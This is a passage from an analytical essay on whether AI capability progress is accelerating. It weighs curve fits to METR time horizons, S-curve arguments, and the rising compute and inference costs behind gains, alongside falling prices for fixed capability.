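| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A constant percentage increase in the rate |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at the date t₀ |

Epoch took the logarithm of METR's horizon before fitting the curves, so a straight line means exponential growth, and an exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking. Only the reasoning split and the broken line could have shown a slowdown. Epoch restricted the other six candidates to straight or upward-bending shapes and included no S-curves. The study therefore tests acceleration against steady progress and has little bearing on whether progress will level off.

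Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who refits each curve as new models come out. Suppose the scores at six-month intervals are 100, 104, 108, 112, 124, 132 and 140. A straight line fitted to the first four scores forecasts 116 for the fifth, which is 8 too low. A line fitted to the first five forecasts 126.4 for the sixth, which is 5.6 too low, and a line fitted to the first six forecasts 135.7 for the seventh, which is 4.3 too low. A line fitted to only the fifth and sixth scores forecasts the seventh exactly.

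Epoch did this with real scores, starting from a minimum of four or five data points per curve and adding one at a time. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the next six months. It repeated this on four versions of the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like fast progress, and its broad conclusions held in all four. It also dropped data points to see whether the ranking flipped, though it describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

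Fitting reasoning models separately gave the best forecasts on three of the four measures. Reasoning models began at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each of those three measures, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters a lot because if the separate reasoning trend is right, progress will continue at its present fast but steady rate, whereas a hyperbola would mean that the rate is about to rise sharply.

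Epoch also chose the split after it was widely known that reasoning models had changed the field. Cross-validation tests how well the two lines forecast, but not whether a forecaster in early 2024 would have known to draw the second one.

On WeirdML V2 a single straight line did best. Epoch offers two explanations. One is that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restrictive set-up, so it may have missed the gains seen elsewhere. That would mean the acceleration is real but narrow, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on work that computers can't easily check. The other is that the test may be unable to reveal a break, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, in which case WeirdML is nearly irrelevant to the question. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the exception is only a reason for caution about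 how general the acceleration is.

A common argument for accelerating curves, which Todd relays in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially because a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the recent releases he looks at, gave this little support. Its horizon was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, well within the margin of error, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

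### A jump or a steeper slope

A one-time jump in AI capability brings later advances forward by a fixed amount, while a faster rate of progress brings them forward by more each year. The capability estimates of Ho and colleagues show how easy it is to confuse the two. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the frontier rose from 1.60 units to 1.81, or 0.17 a year. Twelve weeks later o1-mini reached 2.16, a bigger gain than in the previous 15 months. GPT-5 reached 2.65 in August 2025, a rate of 0.54 units a year since o1-mini. Measuring from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three months earlier, gives 0.74 a year because that period includes the jump.

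Ho and colleagues fitted a broken line to the frontier. It bent in April 2024, when its slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The first reasoning model came out five months later, which makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the change. A jump in September could explain the early date. If the two halves of a broken line have to meet, the line can't show a jump, so it bends earlier, where the steeper line crosses the old one. The bend comes before the jump by the size of the jump divided by the change in slope. With these slopes, a jump of only 0.14 units in September would move the bend back to April.

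More data would separate a jump from a steeper slope, but it takes time to accumulate. Suppose four frontier models come out at even intervals over one year, and their scores on Epoch's published index scatter around the true trend by about 3 points. A slope fitted to them has a standard error of 4 points a year, so a true rate of 15 could easily look like anything from 7 to 23. Seven models over two years would narrow that range to 12–18.

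False alarms are common too. In artificial data, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. On average, it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the series that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If one series in five accelerated, about 60% of the alarms would be false even if the method never missed a real acceleration.

Epoch's index looks steady for most of the two years since reasoning models arrived:

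| Model | Date | Index | Points per year since the previous row | Points per year from this model to Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | – | 17 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 27 | – |

All the figures in the last column share an end point, and the shortest window gives the fastest but least reliable estimate of the pace. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at about the upper edge of Epoch's 90% prediction interval, and about one new score in 20 should land above that edge even if the trend hasn't changed. With five new records a year and independent errors, that would happen at least once in nearly a quarter of years. The series so far supports one break, in 2024, followed by roughly constant progress. A second break in late 2026 is possible, but one score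 is weak evidence for it.

Better evidence for a recent break comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's own version of the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes unreleased models.

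The interval excludes an unchanged rate, but the choice of start date could still distort the comparison. METR notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The later period also includes the jump at Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, suggests that this jump may be temporary. Zvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a return to the old pace after the jump. His argument is reasonable, but the series covers only one year.

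### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

An S-curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and an inflection at time t₀ has the formula

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before the inflection, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. The formula then reduces to

y ≈ L·e^(−kt₀) · e^(kt)

which is an ordinary exponential. The ceiling and the date of the inflection appear only together, in the factor L·e^(−kt₀). A high ceiling with a late inflection therefore produces the same early data as a low ceiling with an early one. If the horizon doubles every four months, a curve with ten times the ceiling and an inflection 13 months later looks identical at the start.

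At every date, the S-curve is below this exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. With a four-month doubling time, the shortfall is 11% twelve months before the inflection, 33% four months before it and 50% at the inflection. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half its estimate to more than twice. Even a model measured at the inflection could therefore appear to be still on the exponential.

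The growth rate is a better warning sign than any single score. On an S-curve, it falls in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling, so by the inflection point the doubling time is twice what it was at the start, eight months instead of four. If the doubling time lengthened over several successive models, that would be good evidence of a coming plateau. METR rejects S-curves partly because it has seen no such slowing, and partly because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. That is a good reason to doubt any particular ceiling, but it also means the data can't rule out a ceiling close to current levels.

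### The plateau that failed to appear

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve, with its inflection on 6 June 2025, to the raw horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The table shows how much weight fitting raw horizons gives the newest models, using METR's old-suite estimates for eight of them and a hypothetical curve that misses each estimate by 20%.

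| Model | Horizon in minutes | Error in minutes | Share of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 1.1 | under 0.1% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 11 | 4% |
| o3 | 94 | 19 | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 109 | 22 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 28 | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 173 | 35 | 41% |

The last four models account for 95% of the total. If the errors were in logarithms, each model would count for one eighth.

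Those four models came out between April and November 2025, and their horizons, plotted in minutes, lie fairly close to a straight line. An S-curve is straightest around its inflection, so the best fit puts the inflection in or near that period. There was some reason to suspect a slowdown, since the horizon took about 247 days to double from o3 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which is slower than the trend since 2019. But the doubling time is 137 days if measured from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, so a single release turned the apparent slowdown into a speed-up.

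Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Even with the public tasks excluded, METR's estimate of its time horizon is about seven hours, twice the fitted curve's maximum.

Scott Alexander used the failure as his main example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, alongside two older ones. United Nations demographers repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries the rates kept falling at the same pace. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued at its old rate. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but he objects to forecasters who assume it will flatten just when they are looking.

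He is right about that, but he chose his examples because the predictions failed. A list of correctly predicted plateaus might be just as long, and he mentions epidemics and airspeed records as growth that did level off. The examples show that predicting an S-curve requires evidence beyond the fact that growth can't last forever, such as a known physical limit or a resource about to run out. He asks sceptics to supply a model based on such evidence or accept a default forecast based on how long the trend has already lasted (Lindy's law).

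### When one S-curve follows another

Besides fitting a single curve, Ge and colleagues proposed a mechanism. They treat a model's horizon as the product of base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base ability was levelling out, and it will stop unless another source of improvement takes over.

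They also prove a theorem about a simplified case, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections are multiplied. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, it keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate, and after the last it levels off. With three S-curves, the growth rate steps down from three units to two, then one, then roughly zero. Sustaining exponential growth therefore requires new S-curves to start as the old ones level off.

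METR's chart does not look like the middle of that sequence, since its doubling time became shorter after reasoning models arrived. The version the authors fitted can accommodate this because it lets reasoning start from almost nothing and then multiply the total. They acknowledge that they had only 15 models, judged the fit on the same data they used to make it, and used more adjustable parameters than METR did. They also say that the multiplication assumption needs much more testing and that continued exponential growth remains plausible. Their two-part model fits worse than their single S-curve, with a mean squared error of 204 against 27, though they estimated the two in different ways.

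The two-part forecast held up longer than the single curve, staying close to METR's exponential until July 2026 before flattening. At the long-run pace, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes to a little over six hours by then. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection, and both components had passed theirs, so the forecast's ceiling could be no more than four times that level, or about 26 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon really is a working week, it has already exceeded this ceiling as well.

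New evidence suggests the paper was right about the stall in base ability but wrong to model it as permanent. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The gains of that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training. Improvement then resumed with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was very large. However, OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact. If the graph is roughly right, pretraining went through a second period of rapid growth, which a single S-curve can't describe.

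Alexander's example of airspeed shows how such a sequence ends. As propeller aircraft approached their limits, jets replaced them, and each of three or four generations of engine raised the speed record. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

Suppose that each new AI method multiplies the horizon by 16 over 16 months and then gives no further gain, and that a new method arrives every 16 months. The horizon then doubles every four months on average for as long as new methods keep arriving on schedule. In the last month of the third method, a trend fitted to the whole record would still show a four-month doubling time, whether or not anyone had a fourth method ready.

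## Counting progress against compute and cost

All the trends so far show capability over time, without the cost of each gain. Developers have multiplied the computation behind their models every year, so even if capability rises steadily over time, each extra dollar may be adding less of it.

### A steady gain at a rising price

Let C be a model's capability and K the compute that its developer spends on training it. A simple version of the scaling laws is

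C = a + b·log₁₀(K)

where b is the number of points gained each time compute grows tenfold. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, relays two estimates from Epoch AI. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the chip performance that a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together they imply that the cost of the largest training run grows about 3.4-fold a year. The table starts from an invented run that costs $100 million. It sets b at 21.5, so that a fivefold increase in compute brings 15 points, roughly the recent yearly gain on Epoch's index.

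| Year | Training compute | Capability | Cost of the run | Extra cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | $100 million | – |
| 1 | 5 | 115 | $336 million | $16 million |
| 2 | 25 | 130 | $1.1 billion | $53 million |
| 3 | 125 | 145 | $3.8 billion | $177 million |
| 4 | 625 | 160 | $12.7 billion | $593 million |

The gain is the same every year, but a point takes 38 times as much compute in year 4 as in year 1. dC/dt is constant as long as compute (K) grows by the same factor every year, but dC/dK is proportional to 1/K, so each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before.

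If compute doubled every ten months instead of every five, it would grow 2.2-fold a year, and the yearly gain would fall from 15 points to 7.5. Halving the yearly growth factor instead, from 5 to 2.5, would leave a gain of 8.5 points. Progress would slow sharply even though compute was still growing fast and nothing about the technology had changed.

### Ord's case that recent gains are expensive

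Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the newer ways of spending compute give even poorer returns than pretraining did. By his account, each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. This kind of scaling stalled in late 2024, he says, and developers turned to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning when models are used.

He compares the two using a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training compute. In general, the increase in reinforcement learning compute has to be the square of the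 increase in inference compute to have the same effect, so 100 times the training compute matches 10 times the inference compute.

In a later OpenAI graph, a 10,000-fold increase in training raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which fits this rule. Ord also points out that o1 needs about three times as many tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes) as o3, which had ten times the training. He sees the same gap between o3 and GPT-5, but he doesn't know how much reinforcement learning went into GPT-5, so that comparison adds little evidence.

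Poor returns from reinforcement learning hardly mattered while it was a tiny share of the total cost. In the table, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in performance.

| Compute for reinforcement learning (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
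| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

A graph from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the middle row by July 2025. Ord thought other developers were close behind, with perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left. He estimates that a further gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take a million times the training compute, which is out of reach.

The remaining option is inference, which the operator pays for with every answer. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the older model that he takes to be its base. He estimated what the reasoning model would score if it wrote no more than the base model, and attributed the rest of the gain to longer output. On a set of hard mathematics problems, better training added 6 percentage points and longer output added 28. The figures were 9 and 15 on GPQA Diamond,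 which consists of graduate-level science questions, and 4 and 45 on AIME-style problems. Longer output therefore accounts for between 63% and 92% of the gain, at up to 30 times the cost per answer.

A company can spread the cost of training over all the answers it sells, but it pays for inference on each one. An extra $100 million of training adds one cent to the cost of each answer if the company sells ten billion. A thirtyfold increase in inference raises the cost of a one-cent answer to 30 cents, however many the company sells.

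One of Ord's premises has since weakened, because OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that pretraining began to yield worthwhile gains again with GPT-5.3. If so, developers have a source of improvement that he had largely dismissed, though it still requires exponentially more compute.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR's time horizons could be rising partly because more money is spent running the models on each task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* proposes checking this with an "hourly" cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task as long as its 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. If a model has a two-hour horizon and an attempt at a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

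Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total bills, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes well beyond. He instead annotated a METR chart that shows how long a task each model can manage as its spending rises. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1. A model's "sweet spot", as Ord calls it, is the point where its curve touches the line with the lowest hourly cost. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the task length. Beyond it, returns diminish until the model reaches its saturation point, which Ord places where the slope has fallen to a tenth, a threshold he admits is arbitrary. There, spending 10% more increases the task length by only 1%.

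| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of its final plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (its full horizon of 1.5 hours) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about $120 |

At these rates, a GPT-5 attempt costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The longer task takes less than three times as long but costs nearly 25 times as much. At o3's full horizon, each attempt costs $525, compared with $180 for the engineer, and o3 fails half the time.

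Ord warns against relying on the OpenAI figures. METR estimated those prices from o1's costs, and he suspects the true prices are several times lower, which would put both models well below the human rate. He also had data on only a handful of models, and some of their curves jump at the end because the models didn't give their answers until the last moment.

He calls his result "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. That seems a little strong, because he found that models with longer horizons tend to cost more per hour but didn't plot cost against release date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 both have sweet spots at about 40 cents an hour, though Grok 4 is newer and can do much longer tasks. He has better evidence that the last stretch of each model's horizon is very expensive, because this shows up within each curve and doesn't depend on comparing prices between companies.

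### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that extra inference is usually more cost-effective than extra reinforcement learning on tasks a model can already solve with enough effort. It also agrees that reinforcement learning lets models solve harder tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs, which users must pay for.

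Its main objection is that the cost of a given capability falls over time. Ord compared models that were state of the art when they came out, which doesn't show how cheaply a later model can match them. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation) and find ways to run any given model with less computation. They also teach models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Chips are also improving. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but that is still a rate of about fivefold a year.

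Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 graphs, so Ord had to read the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better algorithms can also change those slopes, and in one published experiment at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was such a small part of the training cost, so its early results probably understate what later methods achieve.

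The reply comes with reservations. Models may have a minimum size below which they can't do general work as agents, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. These distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice, so benchmark results would overstate how fast costs are falling.

Epoch's reply only partly answers Ord, because Epoch is right about old capabilities but Ord is right about new ones. A company that can wait a year avoids most of the cost, but each new record on METR's chart can still depend on spending more than the last one required.

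### Cheaper and dearer at once

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on both halves of the argument, covering April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates the price of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest listed price. It then estimates how fast the price of a fixed score fell, using models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. The last column, calculated from the paper's coefficients, shows how much more slowly scores improve when the price of running the test is held fixed.

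| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | 90% interval | Slower progress at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 48% |
| AIME-style problems (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 19% |

The programming estimate uses 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility that prices rose, while the cost of running the record-holding models increased between threefold and 18-fold a year.

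Both can happen. Suppose there is a fivefold yearly fall and a threefold yearly rise, and a new model sets a record every year, with scores A, B and C.

| Year | Price of score A | Price of score B | Price of score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 (record) | – | – |
| 1 | $0.20 | $3.00 (record) | – |
| 2 | $0.04 | $0.60 | $9.00 (record) |

Someone who always buys the best model pays three times as much every year. Someone who needs only score A pays a fifth as much. A third buyer, who never spends more than $1, gets score B about eight months after its release and score C about 16 months after its release. This buyer sees steady progress at about 59% of the speed of the record. If prices fall by a factor of f a year and record costs rise by a factor of r, the general formula is

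speed at a fixed price ÷ speed of the record = ln f / (ln f + ln r)

With f between 5 and 10 and r between 3 and 18, progress at the frontier would drop to between 36% and 68% of its present speed if developers stopped raising their spending per task. This range is only a rough guide, because its extremes combine results from different benchmarks.

The mathematics results seem to contradict Ord, who found that longer output mattered most on mathematics problems. But he measured a single step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over 19 months, during which later ones reached the same scores with fewer or cheaper tokens. On their charts, a model that cost ten cents to run matched the mathematics score of a $1 model about three months later. Developers probably achieved the first jump by spending more on inference, then quickly found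 ways to get the same scores for less.

Newer figures show prices falling even faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye's summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), reports that an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question, and that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

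The price of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. That favours Epoch's side of the argument, since a threefold premium disappears in three months at the initial rate. But Roodman and Bye think developers may briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. In that case, part of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical progress.

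Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a much slower decline. It uses the methods statisticians apply to computer prices, which estimate how the price of a given quality changes across all the models on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, the listed price per token, adjusted for capability, fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), whereas a 13-fold fall is 92%. The two estimates needn't agree, because Zhu averages over hundreds of models, while Roodman follows the cheapest route to a score and counts the tokens used. But even the price of the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability fell only 37% to 57% a year in Zhu's data, which makes a universal 13-fold decline hard to believe.

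The decline in Zhu's index is also oddly timed. Half of it came in two months of 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, though the uncertainty over those seven months is wide enough to include a moderate fall.

Buyers care more about the price of a finished task than the price of a token, but nobody has yet published a reliable series of task prices. In August 2026, the first version of Zhu's paper claimed that the price of a finished task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices were falling. This would have strongly supported Ord, but the November revision withdraws the claim. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month. None of the revised estimates distinguishes a rise from a fall, and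 they cover only 14 of the 87 models that Roodman's analysis found to be cheapest for their performance.

Total spending can rise even when the price of a token falls, because people buy more tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that the price has dropped more than 90% since 2023, while an index of spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026.

### How much comes from better algorithms

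Algorithmic efficiency is the improvement in what developers can get from a given amount of computation. To estimate it, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone may download and run. Many companies compete to offer these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. The price of achieving a given score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves roughly threefold a year for better algorithms, training data and model designs.

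The 90% intervals are wide, from about 1.4-fold to eightfold. When the sample includes every open model, not only those that improved on earlier ones, the estimate for the science benchmark falls to 0.85, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. The paper cites a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, with hardware held constant, as agreeing with its result, but that is only about 1.8-fold a year.

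The spread matters because the effects of algorithms and compute multiply. If A is algorithmic efficiency, the earlier formula becomes C = a + b·log₁₀(A·K). The next table starts from the same yearly gain of 15 points and fivefold compute growth, and shows what would happen if compute growth changed. It applies the range above to training, although Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models.

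| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share of progress from compute | Points a year if compute growth halves | Points a year if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1.8-fold | 73% | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| 3-fold | 59% | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| 8-fold | 44% | 11.7 | 8.5 |

Even the most favourable row shows a clear slowdown if compute stops growing. The table may be too optimistic, because it treats the two inputs as independent. A developer can distil a cheap model only after someone has paid for the expensive one, and researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

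### What could slow compute by 2030

According to Heffernan, Epoch attributes the growth in training compute to developers each year using about 1.7 times as many chips, running them 1.5 times as long, and getting 1.4 times the speed from each. These figures are rough, since they multiply to about 3.6, not five. Longer runs are the easiest to rule out as a lasting source of growth. At that pace, a three-month run would become a 15-month run within four years, and its chips and methods would be out of date before it finished.

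Some of the past growth can't be repeated either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch that capacity to AI, but only once. By April 2026 demand exceeded supply, and Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported that an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier.

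Electricity is the most widely expected limit. Okaz's *غولدمان ساكس يحذر* reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres worldwide will use 170% more power in 2030 than in 2025, or about 22% more each year. The energy efficiency of AI supercomputers has been improving by about 34% a year. If both rates hold, computing capacity will grow about 1.6-fold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold annual growth that Bogaart and colleagues report since 2024. AI compute could grow faster than this if AI took a larger share of data centres, and frontier training compute could grow faster still if it took a larger share of AI compute, but these shares can't grow indefinitely.

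Building is slow too. Okaz reports that a new American power project typically takes about five years to go from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. It also reports that 86 projects have been cancelled or badly delayed since January 2026, 76 of them because of local opposition. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Goldman thinks only half of the planned data-centre capacity may materialise in the near term.

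The tenfold gap in TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* is between growth rates. According to the insurance broker Howden, data centres' demand has grown 19% a year since 2000, and the grid 2%. Data centres took up only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. If both rates continued, their share would reach about 11% in 2030, which would be a serious strain but far from a tenfold shortfall. Developers are also building their own gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid.

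Money may run short sooner. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027* describes a Brookings paper forecasting that five large technology companies' combined capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. The article also quotes a Wells Fargo analyst who says most investors expect a marked slowdown in 2028. Epoch AI, however, concluded in August 2026 from a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

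### Telling bought progress from discovered progress

The most direct way to test how much progress depends on growing spending is to compare successive models at the same price. METR could publish the longest tasks that each new model completes for, say, $10 per hour that the task would take a person. If that length stayed flat while the record time horizon kept doubling, the record would be rising because developers were spending more on inference. If both rose equally fast, developers would be getting more from each dollar.

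Gundlach and colleagues come closest to this with their charts of the best score available below a given price. On the science benchmark, progress among the cheaper models levelled off, which fits the idea that much of the measured progress came from spending more. On mathematics and programming, cheap models improved almost as fast as expensive ones. The science result is uncertain, however, because when they restricted their data to the seven record-holding models, adding price to the calculation didn't change the trend.

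Comparing models at a fixed price per task can miss growth in the cost of training them. Outsiders would also need to compare models trained with the same amount of compute in different years, but developers rarely publish those amounts.

A slowdown in compute growth would provide a harsher test. If compute alone had been driving progress and its growth fell from fivefold to 1.6-fold a year, Epoch's index would slow from 15 points a year to between four and five. If algorithms had also been adding a threefold gain each year and continued to do so, the index would slow to about nine. If it kept gaining 15 points a year for several years after the slowdown, the gains would be very hard to explain by developers' spending alone.

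## Which tasks the trend covers

AI has improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models directly on whether they succeeded. Wiblin says that METR and others have found that the amount of such feedback available is the best single predictor of where AI advances quickest. Developers also have commercial reasons to focus on code, since programmers are expensive and better coding models help build the next ones.

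If a model solves a certain programming problem one time in ten, about six of 64 attempts will succeed, and within minutes training can strengthen whatever the model did in those six. A shop manager might want to know whether a new pricing policy raises profit by 2%. If monthly profit swings by 20% for other reasons, the manager needs about 800 months of trading under each policy to tell a real effect from luck, and more computing power can't shorten that wait.

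Wiblin calls the two kinds of work clean and messy. A clean task has a full specification and a result that someone can check soon afterwards. A messy task has unclear goals or slow, ambiguous feedback, and early choices often change the later work. Most jobs contain both. Developers can also make some messy tasks cleaner. For business reports, they can write a checklist, have a second model mark drafts against it, and train on the marks. This works only as well as the checklist does, because the model learns whatever earns marks.

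### Whether users can depend on the results

Gary Marcus objects that a 50% bar doesn't measure dependable performance. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless", because three such tasks in a row would all succeed only 12.5% of the time. If each task had an 80% chance, all three would succeed 51% of the time. Kirgis therefore reads METR's chart at 80% success, and thinks it still refutes the strongest claim that progress has stalled.

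The 12.5% assumes that failures are random, but they aren't. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave each model five attempts at 80 data-analysis tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded on 64% of attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 64% chance of success, the model would have solved nearly every task at least once and 11% of them all five times. It actually solved 81% at least once and 41% all five times, so it was reliable on about two-fifths of the tasks, inconsistent on another two-fifths, and never solved the rest. This pattern helps only users who know in advance which tasks the model solves reliably. Otherwise, someone has to check every answer.

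Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. When Kirgis and others at Princeton ran models repeatedly on the same tasks, they found that success rates had risen a lot from one generation to the next, but models were only somewhat better at getting the same result each time, and their methods and costs varied about as much as before. Later models look more consistent. On the data-analysis test, Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved 62.5% of tasks on all five attempts, while the best single-attempt score of any model is 71.3%.

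The usual reply to Marcus is that a stricter bar lowers the time horizon without slowing its growth. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is

h₈₀ = h₅₀ / 4^(1/β)

If the slope β is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons have the same doubling time. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found similar doubling times for the two, with the 80% horizon about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. METR's later estimates for the two horizons on the old task suite diverged.

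| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

Over those nine months, the 50% horizon doubled about every 115 days and the 80% horizon about every 320 days. At 80% success, progress in 2025 was much slower than the famous chart shows.

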